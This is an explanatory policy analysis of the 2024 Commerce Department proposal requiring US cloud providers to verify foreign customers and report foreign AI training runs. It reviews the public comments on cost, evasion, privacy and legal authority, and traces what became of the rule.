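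The law firm Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024) counts 522 comments on the proposal, compared with 21 when Commerce first asked about identity checks in 2021. Cloud companies and their associations mostly wanted BIS to narrow the rule or start again. Privacy groups shared some of their objections. Two researchers at Georgetown University supported the identity checks but not yet the AI reports.

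### The two orders behind the rule

Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It required Commerce to propose identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud providers, and allowed the department to restrict customers linked to cyberattacks. Biden's AI order added reports on foreign AI training, and required providers to make sure their foreign resellers also checked customers' identities.

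In its proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it was concerned about rented servers because foreign hackers had used them to steal trade secrets, spy, and threaten critical infrastructure such as power grids. After an attack, the hackers could quickly move to other servers. If they had rented through a foreign reseller that kept no customer records, investigators might never identify them.

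### How a foreign customer would sign up

Suppose a video game studio in Brazil wants to rent servers from an American provider. The provider would follow its own written procedures, which the rule calls a Customer Identification Program (CIP):

1. The provider finds out whether the studio and its beneficial owners are foreign. A beneficial owner is a person who owns or controls at least 25% of the company, or has substantial control over it in some other way.
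2. It collects their names, addresses, payment details, email addresses and telephone numbers. It also records the IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) from which they use the account.
3. It verifies these details, using documents, other methods or both, until it reasonably believes it knows who the customer is.
4. If it cannot verify them, it may refuse the account, limit it while it keeps trying, or close it.
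5. It keeps the records for at least two years after the studio closes the account or last uses it.
6. It checks periodically that the information is still correct, and the studio has to report any new beneficial owners.

Each provider would certify to Commerce every year that its customer identification program met the rule, but would not routinely send the department its customers' names. Investigators would have to request them.

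An American company could skip most of these steps, but the provider would first have to establish that the company was American. The rule counts anyone located in the United States as a "U.S. person", so a Brazilian programmer working in Texas could avoid the foreign-customer checks.

If the studio bought its servers from a Brazilian reseller, the reseller would do the checks. The American provider could work only with resellers that had a suitable CIP. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that a reseller had not fixed a problem. BSA (2024) objected that providers cannot see inside a reseller's systems, so they cannot judge whether the reseller is making a good-faith effort to prevent attacks.

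Commerce could also restrict accounts directly. If it found that many people in one country, or one person, were using American cloud services for attacks, it could ban their accounts or set conditions on them for up to a year, and then extend the measure. The draft regulation would give providers 180 days before they had to act, although BIS's explanation of the rule mentions only 30. Six months' notice makes little sense against hackers who, as BIS pointed out, can move to new servers quickly. A restriction with that much notice would be more useful against a reseller with an established business to lose.

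Comments had already changed the plan before BIS published it, and few other changes in these consultations are explained as clearly. BIS said public feedback had persuaded it to leave out a requirement to collect national identification numbers, because checking them would be too burdensome. It also excluded foreign subsidiaries of American providers, as several commenters had asked.

### The case for identity checks

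BIS makes a stronger case that identifying customers would help investigate attacks than that it would prevent them. Suppose a gang shuts down a hospital's computers from a rented server. The name on the account may be false, but if the provider has kept the gang's payment details and IP addresses, investigators may find that the same cryptocurrency wallet paid for 20 other servers. Those servers could lead them to other victims, who might still have time to protect themselves.

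BIS also pointed out that companies in other industries already have to know their customers, to help prevent fraud, theft and the financing of terrorism. Many of the 2021 commenters supported record-keeping across a wide range of cloud services, but some doubted that identity checks would work.

The best outside support came from Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024) at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in *CSET IaaS KYC RFI Response*. They called customer identification "an important and appropriate first step" and thought it could deter some attackers but would not prevent every misuse. They wanted BIS to keep revising the requirements with help from providers.

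### Whether the checks would stop a determined attacker

Commenters described several ways around the checks:

| What the attacker does | Who raised it | Likely effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a stolen identity | CCIA and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition | A careful check of documents might catch it |
| Pays an American to open the account | Institute for Security and Technology | Little, because the customer really is American |
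| Breaks into someone else's equipment | CCIA | None, because the attacker never becomes a customer |
| Rents from a foreign provider | Feldgoise and Dohmen | None, because the rule does not apply |

Hackers were already using the third method. CCIA (2024) cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that took over poorly protected routers and cameras and used them to hide later attacks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) warned that the checks would be a "mere inconvenience" to sophisticated state hackers and might give providers a false sense of security.

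Identity checks would do more against large-scale crime than against careful espionage, because they help more when an attacker needs many accounts. Suppose the checks catch 90% of false identities. A spy who needs one account and can try 50 stolen identities has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). A criminal who needs 500 accounts would have to use about 5,000 identities, which is much more expensive and easier to notice.

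Opponents relied heavily on a 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president and consists mainly of industry executives. The committee concluded that identity checks would be unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers and might enlarge the market for stolen identities. But it also said nobody had briefed it on any rigorous studies of the trade-offs. BIS had no better evidence for the rule, and acknowledged that it lacked the data to calculate the rule's benefits precisely.

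### Which services the rule would cover

The rule defines infrastructure as a service (IaaS) as computing resources on which a customer can run software that is "not predefined". Renting an empty server fits this definition easily. But in its explanation BIS said the definition also covered three other kinds of service:

- Content delivery networks keep copies of websites close to the people who visit them, so that pages load faster.
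- Proxy services pass a user's internet traffic through another computer.
- Domain name resolution services translate a web address into the number of the right server.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members include web hosts, data centres and domain name companies, argued that this contradicted the definition. A virtual private network (VPN), for example, encrypts a customer's traffic and sends it through the provider's server. The customer may choose where the server is but cannot install software on the server. If BIS counted VPNs as proxy services, it would be regulating them under a definition they do not meet.

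This is one of the coalition's best points. BIS may have had good reason to cover proxies, which can hide where an attack comes from, but it should then have changed the definition. It also should have explained more fully why it covered resolving domain names but not registering them.

The coalition also warned that the rule might cover blogs, family photo storage and even websites where people upload a résumé. That reading is a stretch, because someone who writes a blog does not normally choose the software that runs it. But the coalition pointed out that the Motion Picture Association had argued in an earlier comment for covering web hosting and domain registration. A small company facing a fine of $250,000 or more per violation might not want to rely on the narrower reading.

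BSA wanted BIS to state that the rule excluded both finished online software and platforms where customers build applications with the provider's own tools. The coalition instead suggested limiting "software" to programs that can harm other systems, and excluding services whose customers only choose from ready-made options. BSA's wording would be easier to apply than the coalition's, because a provider cannot always tell in advance whether a program could harm other systems.

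### Costs and foreign competitors

BIS estimated that the rule would cost companies a total of between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range was so wide mainly because BIS did not know how many companies resold cloud services, and it assumed that between 25 and 1,837 would be affected. The coalition thought a census category with more than 17,000 hosting and data companies better fit the rule's definition.

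BIS also assumed that each company would have 100 to 1,000 new accounts to check a year, and that each check would take about 20 minutes. At that rate, 1,000 accounts would take about 333 hours. A popular web host with 50,000 new foreign customers would need nearly 16,700 hours, the work of about eight full-time employees.

The coalition compared BIS's estimate of 20 minutes with a survey in which banks took 31 to 210 days and spent $500 to $4,500 to review a customer. This comparison probably exaggerates the burden, because a review that takes months is likely to concern a complicated business rather than someone renting a small server. The coalition's estimate for a small provider is more useful. One member expected that setting up a CIP would take at least a year of engineering work and could cost more than $1 million. Large providers could afford that, but some small hosts might stop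 accepting foreign customers.

Small American providers could adopt another company's CIP only if they resold that company's services. BIS could have helped other small providers by publishing a model CIP. It rejected a general exemption for small companies, arguing that leaving even small ones unregulated could let attackers target the entire network.

CCIA warned that the cost might also lead providers to end some free services, including protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic. Small businesses and civil society groups use these services, so a rule meant to improve security could leave them more exposed to attack.

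Several commenters expected foreign customers to switch to providers outside the United States. The Brazilian studio might choose a European company that let it start work immediately without asking about its owners. BSA therefore wanted providers to be allowed to open accounts before they finished checking identities. That would be reasonable for a small server with limited permissions, but an attacker with full access could complete an attack before the provider finished the check.

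Feldgoise and Dohmen's more complete answer was to persuade allied governments to adopt similar checks. This would protect American companies' business and leave attackers fewer providers that don't identify their customers. But it would take years, and some countries would never agree.

### Personal data

CDT (2024) supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but worried about the identity records providers would keep. BIS had not said which documents could prove that a customer was American, or how to check them. CDT expected many providers to ask for passports and keep copies in case of an audit, including those of journalists and dissidents. It wanted BIS to list the acceptable evidence and make providers destroy documents promptly after confirming that a customer was American.

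BIS had partly limited the sensitive data involved by letting providers keep a description of a foreign customer's document instead of a copy. But providers would still have to store payment details, home addresses and a history of IP addresses. CDT pointed out that these collections would attract the hackers the rule was meant to stop. It also thought that keeping such data on every foreign customer, suspicious or not, conflicted with European privacy law.

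BSA wanted providers to keep the records for no more than 90 days. That would greatly reduce the amount of data at risk but might defeat the purpose of collecting it. If the hospital discovered six months later that the gang had first broken in through a rented server, the provider would already have deleted the evidence. BIS could have required providers to delete identity documents quickly and keep payment records and IP addresses for longer.

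The checks could be especially hard on people living under repressive governments. The coalition noted that these people rely on VPNs and private file storage, and might lose access if they could not or would not prove who they were. Using a foreign reseller could add to the risk, since CCIA warned that the local government might demand the reseller's customer records. Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) also warned of a threat to free speech online. Excluding VPNs from the checks would remove much of this danger, but an activist who needs to rent a server would still face it.

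The largest providers also objected. Friedman (2024), in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, reports that Microsoft asked BIS to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements". Friedman also reports, in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*, that Amazon Web Services raised security concerns.

### Reports on foreign AI training

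Separately from the identity checks, a provider would have to report within 15 days a deal that could result in a foreign customer training a large AI model that might be useful for cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer, estimate the number of operations in the training run, and give the run's expected start and end dates. It would also describe the customer's training practices, how it protected the model's weights, and any serious security breaches in the past four years.

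Providers would have to report only what they had "knowledge" of, but BIS borrowed a broad definition of that word from its export rules. The definition includes awareness that something is highly probable, and an investigator can infer this awareness if a company deliberately ignores the signs. In one of BIS's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for computing time. If the investor has reason to believe the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model, it would have to report the deal.

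The coalition said that providers could not monitor what customers ran on their servers and had "no way of knowing" whether customers were training AI. This is only partly true, because a provider knows how much computing capacity it has rented out. If a customer rented 40,000 AI chips for 90 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, the chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 40% of full capacity. That is above the threshold in Biden's AI order. The customer might be running a finished model rather than training a new one, but the provider would have a good reason to ask.

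Eleven trade associations argued in CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) that the provider is less likely to know how the customer protects its weights or whether it has had a breach. They wanted providers to be allowed to rely on a customer's own statement about its model. As a precedent, they cited a federal rule on television captions, which lets distributors trust programme makers' certifications unless the distributors know or should know that these are false. An AI rule would need the same exception, since a company planning cyberattacks would probably not disclose its plans.

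BIS planned to define the relevant models later, so it was unclear exactly what providers would have to report. CDT thought the draft definition could cover almost any generative model, because it included models that could help with disinformation or with tricking people into revealing passwords. Feldgoise and Dohmen noted that most new language models could write code, which might be enough to qualify.

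Feldgoise and Dohmen preferred a compute threshold, as did BSA, which suggested 10^26 operations. Both acknowledged the threshold's weaknesses. A developer could split the run in the example equally between two providers, each of which would see only about 6 × 10^25 operations. BIS could have required customers to say whether they were also using other providers, although they might lie.

Feldgoise and Dohmen also questioned why BIS wanted to monitor training at all. An attacker can download a model instead of training one, and criminals had already used Meta's Llama 2. They suggested that monitoring how customers used models might be a more precise way to address attacks, if it was technically possible. But this could require providers to look much more closely at customers' work, which would create a bigger privacy problem than counting chips.

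Identity checks make more sense for large training runs than for ordinary servers. At $2 per chip-hour, the run in the example would cost about $173 million, which is too much to charge to a stolen credit card. A hostile government could still use a front company, so information about beneficial owners would matter most here.

Feldgoise and Dohmen nevertheless wanted BIS to delay the AI reports until allies had adopted similar rules. They feared that allied governments would otherwise resent American reports on their own developers, and that those developers might rent computing power elsewhere. The eleven associations suggested covering only customers from "countries of concern". This would cause less friction with allies, but customers from those countries could avoid the rule through a front company in an allied country unless BIS also applied the test to the company's owners.

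### Whether BIS had the legal power

The most serious legal objection concerned the AI reports. The Stored Communications Act restricts what companies that store or process data for the public can tell the government about their customers. CDT argued that the act covers most cloud providers, so officials would need a subpoena, court order or warrant to obtain the information that BIS wanted providers to report automatically. The act has exceptions for emergencies and for customers who consent, but CDT said neither applied. It advised BIS to drop the reports or limit them to providers the act doesn't cover.

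BIS had said that its proposal did not conflict with other federal rules, but it did not discuss this act. CDT's argument does not apply to the identity checks, as CDT recognised, because providers would keep the identity records until investigators obtained them lawfully.

BSA suggested making customers report their own model training. Providers would then not have to disclose customer records, and customers know more about their models than providers do. But a foreign company might ignore an American reporting duty. To address this, BIS could have told providers not to rent out very large clusters until the customer showed that it had filed a report.

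Both executive orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate transactions with a foreign interest during a declared national emergency. CCIA and the coalition made two arguments that the rule went beyond it:

- Providers would have to check every customer to find the foreign ones, so BIS would in effect regulate deals between Americans.
- The act does not allow the president to regulate the exchange of information across borders, "directly or indirectly", and services such as proxies carry information.

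The first argument is weaker than it looks, because any rule on foreign customers requires companies to find out which customers are foreign, and companies already check customers against sanctions lists that rely on the same act. Still, the rule would have been easier to defend if BIS had let providers accept reasonable evidence that a customer was American without collecting more. The argument about information is strongest for proxies, content delivery networks and domain name services. It is weaker for renting out a server to run software, which is much less like sending someone a newspaper. Removing those three services from the rule would therefore also have made it easier to defend.

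The coalition also objected to BIS's plan to define the covered AI models in "interpretive rules", which an agency can issue without taking public comments. BIS had said the definition would be binding, and the definition would determine which deals a provider had to report, so a court would have had good reason to require another round of comments.

### How a provider could avoid the identity checks

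Under the proposal, Commerce could exempt a provider that ran a good programme for detecting and stopping abuse. The provider would look for "red flags", such as unusual account activity, and respond by contacting the customer, suspending the account or calling the police. Commerce would also consider whether the provider cooperated with investigators and shared threat information with other companies. Exempt providers would still have to file the AI reports.

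Industry groups much preferred this approach because it focuses on what customers do rather than who they say they are. A provider may notice an attack even if the attacker signed up with convincing false identification. It can also respond immediately, whereas identity records are mostly useful after the damage is done.

But BIS offered providers little reason to apply for an exemption. It set no deadline for a decision, and could revoke an exemption "at any time", without notice or an appeal. A company might spend a year building a system to detect abuse, lose its exemption, and immediately be in violation because it had no CIP. The Institute for Security and Technology thought this uncertainty might lead some providers to set up a CIP instead.

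The institute wanted BIS to make abuse prevention the default and identity checks the alternative. It proposed minimum standards, a fair process before revocation, and a pause in the one-year deadline for setting up a CIP while a company developed its abuse-prevention programme. BSA wanted companies that met recognised cybersecurity standards to qualify without a formal application. That would be quicker, but a certificate for protecting its own systems does not show that a company can spot customers who attack other people's systems.

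The coalition also asked to exempt ordinary retail services from the identity checks and, for other services, to let providers treat anyone who signed up from an American IP address as American. The IP address exception would make the checks almost worthless, since an attacker can get an American address from a VPN within minutes. The coalition itself had argued that hackers could easily hide their location.

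Combining abuse monitoring with identity checks would have worked better than either alone. Providers could have watched all accounts for abuse and saved the full identity checks for customers who rented a lot of computing power, used a suspicious reseller or showed warning signs. BIS said it wanted checks based on risk, but it required the same minimum information from every foreign customer.

### What happened to the rule

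Akin Gump expected BIS to issue a final rule, but the AGORA database still listed the rule (RIN 0694-AJ35) as a proposal in March 2025. That is the latest clear evidence of its status, so providers probably never had to begin the checks.

Although Biden's order has been revoked, Trump's 2021 order still supports the proposal's identity checks, record-keeping and restrictions on particular customers. It doesn't cover reporting AI training, and BIS had relied on Biden's order for that duty and for the requirement that resellers have their own CIPs. A new version of the proposal with those two requirements would need another legal basis. The 2021 order also depends on a national emergency over cyberattacks, which lapses unless the president renews it each year.

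BSA asked BIS to split the rule in two because the orders had different aims. The eleven associations also wanted a split, to give Commerce more time to rework the AI reports. If BIS had agreed, it could have finished the rule on identity checks without first settling what counted as a dangerous AI model.

Officials and lawmakers later approached foreign AI training through export controls. In May 2025 BIS warned that companies might need a licence if they knew someone would use advanced chips to train AI models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and certain other countries. The warning also covered chips that foreign cloud providers rented to such customers. The licence requirement again depended on what a company knew, but it applied to a few dangerous uses rather than every large training run by a foreigner.

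The House of Representatives passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024. The bill would let Commerce apply export controls when a foreigner uses controlled technology over the internet, as well as when a company ships it abroad. Commerce could then refuse a customer access to powerful chips. The 2024 rule would have allowed such refusals only through its special restrictions on people or countries linked to cyberattacks. Providers would still need to identify their customers to tell which of them needed a licence.
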